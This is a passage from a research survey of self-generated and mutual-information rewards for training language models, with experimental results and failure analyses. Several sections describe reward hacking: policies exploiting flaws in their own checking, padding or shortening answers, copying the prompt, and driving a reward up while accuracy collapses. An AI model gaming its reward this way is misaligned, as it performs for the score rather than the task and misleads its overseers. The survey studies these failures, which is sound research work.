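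The result may not carry over to written mathematics, because a language model solving a word problem seldom ignores the question entirely. Vision models often answer without properly using the image, so rewarding dependence on the image addresses a common cause of error. The most similar text tasks are those where a model neglects part of its input, such as a long document or a condition stated early in a conversation.

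A test on text should include a version that computes the scores from the current policy's probabilities instead of the reference model's. This would compare scores from a frozen model with scores from a changing one under the same online algorithm. The test also needs a control for the effect of adding variation to the reward. Shuffling the information scores among the responses in each group would keep the same spread of rewards while removing any connection between a response and its score.

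## Information rewards tied to answers, environments or source text

Mutual information between prompts and responses rewards a wrong solution as much as a right one if both are specific to the question. Several groups have therefore measured information about something the model did not write and cannot change, such as an image, a known answer or the next word of a real document.

### Descriptions of an image

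Wang and colleagues rewarded whole responses for depending on an image. In *MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model first describes the image, then writes its reasoning and an answer, which a program checks. *MIRL* applies a similar score to the description alone, and also uses that score to decide which responses to finish.

For a question q, an image v and a description of k tokens, the score is

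(1/k) Σₜ log [p(yₜ|v, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / p(yₜ|q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)].

The score is the average pointwise mutual information (PMI) per token between the description and the image, with the question held fixed. One description that gave an angle of 35 degrees and noted a perpendicular line scored 0.42, while "a math problem involving triangles" scored 0.08. Scores above 0.5 add no further reward, so the policy gains little by exaggerating its dependence on the image.

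In the larger of MIRL's two configurations, the model writes ten descriptions for each question. MIRL keeps the six highest-scoring ones and has the model write two complete solutions from each. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision model this way and compared it with DAPO, which trained only on rewards from checked answers. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks. One unit of computation is the amount needed to write one complete solution.

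| Training | Complete solutions per question | Cost per question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.8 |
| DAPO | 8 | 8.0 | 66.3 |
| MIRL | 8 | 9.4 | 68.4 |
| DAPO | 12 | 12.0 | 69.2 |
| MIRL | 12 | 13.8 | 70.2 |
| DAPO | 16 | 16.0 | 69.8 |

MIRL with 12 solutions did slightly better than DAPO with 16, using about 14% less compute. But most of its one-point lead over DAPO with 12 solutions comes from one benchmark, RealWorldQA, where DAPO made the model worse. On the other five benchmarks, the lead averages 0.2 points.

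MIRL's accuracy fell to 68.7% when descriptions were chosen at random and to 68.0% when the lowest-scoring ones were chosen. Selecting by score therefore helps, but even training with the lowest-scoring descriptions kept 13 of the 15 points gained over the untrained model, possibly because the model still has access to the image while it reasons and can recover from a poor description. Zhang and colleagues also report that a run with "MI-only" rewards reached 68.8%. According to their published formulas, that run removed the correctness reward only from the description and still rewarded correct answers in the rest of the response, so it does not test MIRL without a checker.

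### Reasoning steps and a known answer

A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. To label steps for training such a model, researchers often sample several continuations from each step and count how many reach the correct answer. This method, called Monte Carlo estimation, takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) replaces the sampled continuations with a score called CPMI.

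CPMI measures how far a step s shifts the model's probabilities towards the known answer A and away from M wrong answers A₁, …, A_M:

[log p(A|q,s) − log p(A|q)] − (1/M) Σₘ [log p(Aₘ|q,s) − log p(Aₘ|q)]

Each bracket is the PMI between the step and one possible answer, given the question. The correct answer comes from the dataset, and the model usually supplies the four wrong ones.

The wrong answers are essential to the score. Suppose a step doubles the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 and that of a wrong one from 0.2 to 0.4, simply because the model is now more likely to state a number. The first bracket is log 2, or 0.69, although the step has not helped the model choose between the answers. Subtracting the second bracket, which is also log 2, brings the score to zero.

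Lee and colleagues tested this by training process reward models with the full formula and with each part alone. They measured how often each model scored a randomly chosen correct step above an incorrect one. The full formula achieved 0.765, the wrong-answer part 0.725, and the correct-answer part 0.419, which is worse than chance. All three versions need the known answer, because even the wrong-answer part requires knowing which answers are wrong.

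The main experiment used 80,000 solutions to school and competition problems. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, and PRMBench covers several kinds of faulty step. The MATH-500 column gives accuracy when the process reward model picks the best of eight solutions.

| Labels | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH-500 | Labelling time | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
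| Monte Carlo, 8 continuations | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 | 100% | 100% |
| CPMI | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 16% | 2% |
| Monte Carlo for the first step, then CPMI | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4 | 30% | 18% |

CPMI required less computation and was better at judging steps. The gain on MATH-500 is only slightly larger than the standard error of about 2.2 points. When the researchers replaced CPMI with random numbers after the first step, the ProcessBench score fell to 18.7 and the PRMBench score to 23.2, so the CPMI labels carried useful information.

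Lee and colleagues explain CPMI as an approximation to the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions between the model's answer probabilities before and after a step. This explanation assumes that the model's answers after the step match the correct answer, so it fails for misleading steps. If a step makes the model confident in a wrong answer, its CPMI score is negative, but the divergence is large and can never be negative. The divergence measures only how much the answer probabilities changed, and the known answer determines whether the change was good.

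The researchers used CPMI to label existing solutions, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. A policy trained directly on CPMI might learn to guess the answer in its first step, since stating the correct answer raises that answer's probability more than working through the problem carefully would.

### Thoughts and the next word of real text

Known answers are scarce compared with ordinary text, in which every position has a known next token. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use that token as the target. At a chosen position in a document, the model writes a chain of thought c before it predicts the next token x. The reward is

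log p(x|prefix, c) − log p̄(x|prefix),

where p̄ is a baseline model that predicts the token without a thought. The baseline is a running average of the model's past weights. The researchers wanted it to change slowly, because a frozen baseline would become too easy to beat, while one identical to the current model could push the reward towards zero.

The model writes the thought from the prefix alone, so the thought cannot add any information about the next token. Their conditional mutual information given the prefix is therefore exactly zero, even though the formula looks like conditional PMI. The thought can still make information in the prefix easier to use. For example, "17 × 24 =" already determines the next number, but a small model might give 408 a probability of only 0.05. If it first writes 340 + 68, the probability might rise to 0.9, for a reward of log 18, or 2.9 nats.

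*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a quantity that covers such cases. Let V be a set of allowed predictors, and let H_V be the lowest average log loss that any of them can achieve. The usable information is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

An encrypted message may have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but little usable information for someone without the key. A thought can create usable information much as decryption does. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that usable information can be negative for a single example, meaning the predictor would do better without the input. A misleading thought likewise earns a negative reward in RLP.

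The real token is what links the reward to accuracy. Let p* be the true distribution of the next token and p_c the model's prediction after the thought. Averaged over real text, the reward for a thought is

KL(p*‖p̄) − KL(p*‖p_c),

so a thought scores well if it brings the prediction closer to the truth. Suppose the target came from p_c instead, meaning that the model sampled its own next token. The average reward would then be KL(p_c‖p̄), and any thought that sharply changed the prediction would score well, whether it helped or not. If the target came from the baseline, the average would be −KL(p̄‖p_c), and the best thought would change nothing. Hatamizadeh and colleagues did not run either version, but the algebra shows that removing the real text would leave a reward with no connection to accuracy.

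The RLP researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 170 million tokens of reasoning data, applying the reward at one random position per document. Average accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 34.2% to 43.4%. Ordinary next-token training reached 35.0% on the same data and 38.0% on 6 billion tokens, which by their estimate took about as much computation as RLP. Training with RLP on web pages reached 42.1%.

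A KL penalty did not help. In one set of runs, average accuracy was 42.2% without it and about 41.4% with it. *UpSkill*'s runs trained only on the information reward often collapsed without a penalty, so the real text may have partly replaced the penalty in preventing collapse.

The gain was larger for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, whose average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. RLP used only 250 million tokens, about 0.001% of the text the model had already been trained on. So little text could hardly teach so much science, so RLP probably brought out existing knowledge. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checked answers then narrowed the lead over a model without RLP from 18.5 points to 2.8. For the small Qwen model, a lead of 5.7 points after one billion tokens of RLP shrank to 3.2. The remaining leads suggest that RLP adds something later training doesn't fully replace. A run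 with random rewards would be a useful control, especially for Qwen models.

### Actions judged in hindsight

An agent is a model that acts in an environment over many steps. In one text game, an agent has to find a recipe, collect ingredients and cook a meal. The game gives points for actions such as chopping a tomato, but none for picking up the knife beforehand. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called MISE to fill in the missing rewards. After each game, the same model reads the full record of the game and scores every action as good (1) or bad (−1).

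Their theorem relates these scores to the mutual information between an action a and the future f, given the history h. They first define a hindsight policy, which chooses actions with knowledge of the future:

π_P(a|h,f) ∝ ref(a|h) exp(r(h,a,f)/β),

where r is the self-evaluation. They then compare it with the agent's policy π, which cannot see the future. Multiplying and dividing the ratio π_P(a|h,f)/π(a|h) by π_P(a|h), the hindsight policy's average over futures, splits the KL divergence into two parts:

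KL(π_P(a|h,f)‖π(a|h)) = I(A;F|H) + KL(π_P(a|h)‖π(a|h)),

with the left side averaged over futures.

Yao and colleagues conclude that training on self-evaluations minimises this mutual information along with the second KL term. But π does not appear in the mutual information term, so for a given hindsight policy, training π can reduce only the second term. For example, if an ingredient is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the right door is obvious in hindsight, the mutual information is log 2. An agent that has to choose beforehand cannot reduce it. The identity also reverses the order of the two policies in the KL divergence that reward training minimises, so it describes the training only loosely.

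The second term does give a reason for calibration. It pulls the agent towards whatever the evaluator prefers on average, including its biases. MISE therefore adds a reward based on the gap between the share of points the agent earned from the environment and the share of its actions that it judged good:

2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × |gap|, 0, 1) − 1,

where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the gap is at most 0.1 and falls to −1 at a gap of 0.6. It checks only the proportion of good actions, so an agent could earn full marks while praising the wrong ones.

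In practice, calibration helped. Llama 3 8B tended to rate checking which items it was carrying favourably. These checks made up 8.5% of its actions before training, 24.3% after training on uncalibrated self-evaluations, and 14.3% after MISE. On 764 hand-labelled actions, the accuracy of its self-evaluations rose from 67.3% to 72.3% with MISE but fell to 65.9% without calibration.

In new cooking games, the untrained Llama model's success rate was 17.2%. PPO with the game's points alone raised it to 24.5%, uncalibrated self-evaluations to 25.6%, and MISE to 28.9%. Random self-evaluations gave 19.0% and reversed ones 0.2%, so bad self-evaluations can cancel the benefit of the environment's reward. Averaged over three kinds of task, MISE beat uncalibrated self-evaluation by 1.8 to 3.3 points across three base models.

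The claim that these small models performed comparably to GPT-4o is based on environments in which they had trained, where Llama averaged 36.5% and GPT-4o 40.4%. In new environments, Llama averaged 30.5% and GPT-4o 38.3%.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

The remaining method, dual learning, is the closest to using the information shared between prompts and responses. *Towards Unsupervised Language Understanding and Generation by Joint Dual Learning* (2020) trains one model to turn a structured meaning into a sentence and another to turn the sentence back, aiming to recover the original. Translation also works in both directions, and Cheng, She and colleagues, in *Improving Long-Context Translation via Self-Supervised Dual Learning*, use round trips to train models to translate long documents.

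In most tasks, the prompt can't be recovered from the answer alone. For example, countless questions have the answer 8. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits a prompt into a known part and a hidden part, and rewards a response if a model can recover the hidden part from the response and the known part.

To see how this relates to mutual information, start with recovery of the whole prompt:

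I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + E log p(x|y)

Let q(x|y) be the probability that a reconstructing model gives to the original prompt. The average of log p(x|y) − log q(x|y) is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. Replacing p with q therefore gives a lower bound:

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E log q(x|y)

The training set fixes H(X), so making prompts easier to reconstruct raises the bound. With a known part k and a hidden part u, the same argument gives

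I(U;Y|K) ≥ H(U|K) + E log q(u|y,k).

A reward may instead count only exact recoveries. In that case, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, supplies the bound. If there are M equally likely prompts and reconstruction fails for a share e of them, then

I(X;Y) ≥ log M + e log e + (1 − e) log(1 − e) − e log(M − 1).

With 1,000 prompts and 90% success, the mutual information is at least 5.9 nats out of a possible 6.9.

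As with the 2019 dialogue model, copying the prompt earns the highest reward, because it raises the first bound to its maximum, H(X). Hiding part of the prompt from the reconstructing model does not prevent this by itself, because the policy sees the whole prompt and can repeat the hidden part in its response. The reconstructing model must see only the final answer, or other text from which the designers have removed copied prompt text. Translation needs a similar check on the output language, because translating back recovers the original exactly if the sentence was never translated.

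With that protection, reconstruction can distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one, which ordinary mutual information cannot do. In the earlier laundry problem, Raymond does half as much as Sarah and David a quarter as much, so the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts is a quarter of Sarah's. If her 400 pounds are hidden, multiplying the correct answer, 100, by four recovers 400, while the wrong answer, 1,400, gives 5,600 and earns no reward.

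This works only if the reconstructing model interprets the problem correctly. If it also takes David's amount to be four times Sarah's, the difference is 3.5 times her amount, and it calculates 400 from 1,400. A wrong answer therefore gets full reward when both directions share the same mistake. The risk is greater in DuPO because one model performs both tasks. A correct answer can also miss the reward if it doesn't determine the hidden value, as when the question asks only whether a total is greater than 10.

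She et al. report average gains of 6.4 points on four mathematics benchmarks and 2.1 points across 756 translation directions on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. Without training, using reconstruction to choose among a model's responses improved performance by 9.3 points, which suggests that the score often identifies the better ones.

### Separating the two contributions

Three of the full methods can be roughly compared with the outside ingredient alone, which is the answer checker for MIRL and the game's points for MISE. RLP is compared with *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), which also has a model think before predicting the next token of real text, but rewards it only for a correct guess. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with both RLP and Reinforcement Pre-Training themselves. The table gives accuracy or success rates in per cent.

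| Method and test | Before training | Outside ingredient alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRL, six image benchmarks, 12 solutions | 54.8 | 69.2 | 70.2 |
| MISE, new cooking games | 17.2 | 24.5 | 28.9 |
| RLP, mathematics, same input text | 36.0 | 47.5 | 49.6 |
| RLP, mathematics, same number of rewarded tokens | 36.0 | 36.7 | 46.0 |

The outside ingredient accounts for about 93% of the gain in MIRL, 62% in MISE, 84% in the first RLP comparison and only 7% in the second. The first RLP comparison gave the simpler reward more tokens to learn from. With equal numbers of tokens, the graded score probably has an advantage because it can rank several thoughts even when all of them lead to a correct guess or all to a wrong one. The simpler reward could also have produced almost no improvement because it was poorly tuned.

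MISE adds the model's judgements and the calibration term as scores but never computes mutual information, so its remaining 38% is not evidence for an information reward. CPMI and Monte Carlo estimation both use the known answer, but CPMI gave better step labels with a fraction of the computation, which shows a benefit from the information measure itself. DuPO uses the same reconstruction to measure information and to test the answer, so a similar comparison can't separate the two contributions.

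## Long training runs on other self-generated rewards

No long training run on the mutual information between prompts and responses is known. Researchers have done many long runs, mostly in mathematics, on other rewards computed only from a model's own probabilities or samples. Nearly all of these rewards measure confidence, meaning they are high when the model assigns high probability to its own text or when its answers to the same question agree.

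### Early gains from confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which runs GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. For a response of n tokens, self-certainty is

(1/n) Σₜ KL(U ‖ π(·|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The score is zero if the model finds every next token equally likely, and it grows as the model concentrates on a few. Zhao and colleagues reported that Intuitor matched GRPO with correct answers on mathematics and did better on writing code. RENT, from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), rewards low entropy at each token and also improved models' scores on mathematics benchmarks. It is often used for test-time training, in which a model trains on the test questions themselves without seeing the answers.

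In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with Intuitor on about 7,400 problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 24.0% to 34.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 39.2% to 43.5% for Qwen3-1.7B. GRPO with correct answers brought the same two models to 36.1% and 43.8%. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct improved only from 24.7% to 24.9% with Intuitor, but reached 27.6% with GRPO and correct answers.

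These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, the saved copy of the model with the highest validation accuracy. Choosing that checkpoint required correct answers, which Intuitor does not use to compute its reward.

### The sharpening theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) separates certainty rewards, such as those of Intuitor and RENT, from agreement rewards. The main agreement reward is majority voting, in which the policy generates several responses to a question and each response earns 1 if its answer matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

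Let p be the probability that the current policy gives the majority answer. With a KL penalty of weight β, measured from the current policy, the best next policy multiplies the probability of every response with that answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales. The new probability of the majority answer is

p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

At β = 1, a majority answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83, and then 0.93 over three steps. The total probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) at each step. A real update covers only part of the distance to p*, so the theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update covers at least a fixed minimum share of the distance. Under these assumptions, p converges to 1, so the policy ends up always giving the initial majority answer, even if it is wrong. In the limit, different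 solutions leading to that answer keep their relative proportions, and the probability of all other responses falls to zero.

He and colleagues checked this by training on four mathematics problems one at a time, with 1,024 responses per step. The probability of the majority answer started between 7% and 15% and had passed 98% on all four problems by step 50.

The proof covers only majority voting. He and colleagues sketch an argument for most of the other rewards, which relies on more probable responses earning higher rewards, and they leave self-certainty for separate analysis. The theorem also measures the KL penalty from a policy that changes at every step. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the majority answer's probability in the example would stop rising at 0.64. But a fixed reference restrains the policy only if β is large enough. He and colleagues tried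 a β of 0.005, which makes the multiplier e²⁰⁰ and the optimum practically the same as with no penalty.

### Rise and fall

For their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

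They then compared five rewards, tuning the settings for each one separately.

| Reward | What raises it | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability of the response | High probability at every token, and few tokens | Very short answers |
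| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Average log-probability | High average probability per token | Repetition |

Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, so the third reward favours short responses. The last two rewards are averages, so a policy can raise them by padding its response with predictable text.

How soon training collapsed depended on the settings. With majority voting, runs with 32 responses per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer completed a full pass over the data without collapsing. The KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes. They conclude that the limit is fundamental, although the longest run used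 one small model and one reward.

He et al. trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 problems, rewarding average log-probability. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-scoring response was usually wrong, and training on each of them led the model to solve two problems it had not trained on. These were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model was probably already close to solving them.

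### Small datasets

Collapse did not occur when the training set was small enough. He et al. trained for 600 steps on each of several sets, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Accuracy held with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the policy learned to raise the reward while accuracy fell. Across three random seeds, the runs on 32 problems never collapsed and the runs on 512 always did. Test-time training on 40 competition problems was also stable.

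The result held even when the model trained on 32 problems chosen because its majority answers to them were wrong. After 100 steps, its majority answers were still all wrong, but its accuracy on two competition exams had improved. The improvement therefore did not come from learning the correct answers to the training problems.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set causes local overfitting and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. A simpler explanation may be that a problem provides no further learning signal under GRPO once all eight responses to it agree. With 32 problems, the responses soon agree on every problem and training nearly stops, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems on which they still differ.

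### Collapse as a measure of the starting model

The time to collapse varied widely between models. Under majority voting, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 stayed accurate throughout. Larger models did not last longer. For example, Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

He and colleagues turned this into a diagnostic. They record the step at which the majority-vote reward agrees with the true reward for fewer than 1% of responses, which happens when the policy gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to reach this point. The models that took longer also tended to improve more on the 2024 AIME exam after ordinary training on correct answers. The diagnostic used 1.19 billion tokens, compared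 with 6.66 billion for training all seven on correct answers. Seven models and one short exam are not enough to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the theorem, because a model whose most common answers are usually right has more to gain from sharpening and takes longer to be harmed by it.

### Checking an answer instead of trusting it

He and colleagues contrast these rewards with self-verification. In the number game Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination can be hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model wrote a solution and was then prompted again to judge whether the solution was correct. Its judgement served as the reward.

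Around step 200, the policy began to exploit mistakes in its own checking, and the reward became less accurate. The reward's accuracy then recovered and settled above 50% agreement with the true reward, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

He and colleagues class self-verification as external, alongside RLP's use of real text and DuPO's reconstruction of hidden information. They argue that external checks stay reliable as a policy improves. This is true of a compiler, but in self-verification the checker is the model itself, which can make mistakes and change during training. Still, the experiment shows that a self-generated reward can stay useful for longer when computing it involves doing part of the task. Neither confidence nor pointwise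 mutual information (PMI) includes such a check.

### Instruction-tuned models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, had already found that accuracy generally rose and then fell with self-certainty and two entropy rewards. They trained several Qwen models on 7,500 MATH problems, 128 per step. The rise generally lasted about 20 steps, roughly a third of a pass through the data, and in some cases accuracy then fell below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving.

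Most of the early gain came from following the required format, with little improvement in reasoning. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in a solution, became less frequent as training continued. Models tend to be uncertain when they produce those words, so a reward for certainty discourages their use.

Instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse. Zhang et al. attribute this to the models' low initial entropy, because a model that is already confident and follows the format has little left to gain. He et al. doubt that entropy is the underlying cause, because in their runs the base models had higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. The two findings are compatible, since high entropy may allow an early gain without making it last.

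### An attempt to keep the gains

Training on self-certainty collapsed much faster for Lu and colleagues than for He and colleagues. When Lu and colleagues reran Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. Their peak learning rate was three times as high, and they started from an instruction-tuned model and used different problems, so the number of steps before collapse in one set-up is a poor guide to the number in another.

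Their remedy, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), still uses self-certainty but requires a response to score higher than others across most of its range of token certainty. SIF sorts a response's tokens from most to least certain and averages the scores within each of ten 100-token windows spread along that ranking. One response beats another if it scores higher in at least eight windows, and it gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible responses to the same question. SIF excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips groups in which every eligible response gets the same reward.

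The table gives average accuracy on the 12 benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best | SIF, best | SIF, final | Correct answers, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 46.6 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF's final checkpoints beat Intuitor's best ones on all three models, so no one needed correct answers to decide when to stop these runs. Simpler changes failed, including rewarding the two most self-certain responses in each group, which took Qwen3-1.7B to 75.9% before it finished at 6.1%. With 40% of responses discarded at random, the same model finished at 15.1%.

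Lu and colleagues also used SIF for test-time training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On average across seven benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose by 13.2 points and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose by 4.8 points. Sharpening alone would not normally raise the eight-attempt figure, though better formatting could.

The main weakness is that the runs on MATH were short. They stopped after 115 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable run lasted nearly ten times as long before it failed. Two of the three SIF models had already fallen from their best scores. SIF also beat training on correct answers for both Qwen models but not for Llama, and random rewards have raised the scores of some Qwen models too. *Two Is Better Than One* (2026) proposes another way to avoid collapse, by combining several internal rewards. None of these methods uses the mutual information between prompts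 and responses.

### Where mutual information differs from confidence

Confidence depends only on log p(y|x), whereas PMI also subtracts log p(y). In the example with responses A, B and G, the generic G is more probable than A for prompt 1 but has a lower PMI. Training on confidence would eventually make the policy answer both prompts with G, leaving no mutual information between prompts and responses. The sketch by He and colleagues assumes that a more probable response earns a higher reward, which does not always hold for PMI.

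In the example with 1,000 questions, mutual information raised accuracy from 30% to 37.5% by removing "I don't know". Majority voting would lower it to zero, because the most common answer was wrong. If the probabilities of the right and wrong solutions were swapped, majority voting would reach 100% and mutual information only 62.5%.

For multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, PMI ranks the letters in the same order as confidence does if the model uses all of them equally often.

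Training on PMI would probably also encourage different shortcuts. A repeated sentence is about as predictable with the prompt as without it, so repetition adds almost nothing to PMI. Brevity doesn't help either when extra details tie a response more closely to its prompt. More likely failures are repeating the prompt, adding needless detail or, if the score changes with the policy, inventing a code. Runs in *UpSkill* that used only an information reward often collapsed, so subtracting an average does not guarantee stability.

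### Whether a fixed score prevents collapse

The rewards from majority voting and self-certainty change as the policy changes, so each update can strengthen the preference that drives the next one. MIPO's score is fixed, which removes this loop and should help, but an experiment by He and colleagues shows that a fixed reward may not be enough. They generated eight responses to each of 1,024 questions, fixed the rewards according to the original majority answers, and made 1,024 updates. The reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three competition tests fell to zero.

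That run was extreme because it updated on very small batches of old responses, which had caused collapse within 20 steps in another test. The paper's default set-up also has no KL penalty, whereas MIPO's DPO loss always uses the original model as a reference.

Lu and colleagues give a theoretical example that applies more directly. A model initially gives a common wrong answer with probability 0.80, the correct answer with probability 0.19 and a rare wrong answer with probability 0.01. The part of the reward that separates the answers is fixed at 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Training first moves probability from the common wrong answer to the correct one, then from the correct answer to the rare wrong one. The correct answer's probability peaks at about 0.52 and then falls towards zero, even though average self-certainty keeps rising.

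The same thing can happen under MIPO's formula if the three numbers are PMI scores. The common mistake could be a generic reply, and the rare one a long, detailed solution with an error in it. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(PMI/β):

| Weight β | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
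| 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 |

Nam and colleagues used a β of 0.1, but their runs probably stopped well before that optimum, possibly near the best point on the way to it. A fixed score guarantees a definite end point, but the model may be worse there than at the start.

### What MIPO's own runs show

The longest training curves that Nam and colleagues publish are for Llama 1B and Qwen 3B on Multifaceted Bench, with ten rejected responses for each chosen one. The curves level off after 6,000 to 7,000 steps, which they take as a sign that self-improvement eventually saturates. But the curves measure how well the policy tells chosen responses from rejected ones in training, not the quality of new responses. A training measure can improve while responses get worse, as in He and colleagues' runs, where the internal reward approached its maximum while accuracy collapsed.

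The final win rates are more informative. Llama 1B reached 94.1% with ten rejected responses and 91.7% with five, up from 79.8% with prompting alone. Qwen 3B reached 78.6% with ten and 81.0% with five, up from 63.1%. Doubling the number of pairs caused no collapse that the judge detected, but the judge scored how well responses suited the user, so it could have missed a loss of accuracy. The number of steps is also a poor guide to how far the policy moved, because each step used only four pairs and a learning rate of about 10⁻⁷, compared with 512 responses and a rate of 10⁻⁶ in He and colleagues' runs.

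Nam and colleagues experimented only with instruction-tuned models, the kind that gained little from confidence rewards in *No Free Lunch*. The large gains in personalisation suggest that mutual information provides a different training signal. A stock answer can receive the maximum confidence reward, but it scores poorly when the reward compares users. The gains also extended to a much larger model, with the trained Llama 3.3 70B winning between 54% and 62% of comparisons against the original model with prompting, depending on which of four judges was used.

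The contrast is much weaker on questions with right answers. MIPO helped the weakest model most and the strongest hardly at all, and a confidence reward could have produced a similar pattern.

### Predictions for a long run

If MIPO's effect on accuracy is mostly sharpening, a long run should resemble long runs that use confidence as the reward. If the signal mainly removes generic replies, the gains should level off and persist.

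| Measure | Mostly sharpening | Mostly removing generic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new questions | Rises, then falls | Rises, then stays level |
| Questions whose most common answer is a specific mistake | Accuracy falls towards zero | Accuracy holds or rises slightly |
| Variety of answers to one question | Almost disappears | Remains among specific answers |
| Pass@k at large k | Falls | Holds or rises |

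Third, accuracy could fall while responses grow longer and repeat more of the prompt. That would mean the policy had learned to produce responses that score highly on PMI without answering the question.

The test should use questions that need written solutions, because PMI and confidence coincide when answers are single letters. It should also use well over 512 questions, because training on smaller sets can stay stable under any of these rewards. Training one policy on PMI and another on log p(y|x), both computed by the same frozen model, would isolate the effect of subtracting log p(y). A third run, with PMI computed from the current policy, would show the effect of freezing the scoring model. All three runs should continue long after the training loss levels off, with regular tests against known answers that are not used to decide when to stop.
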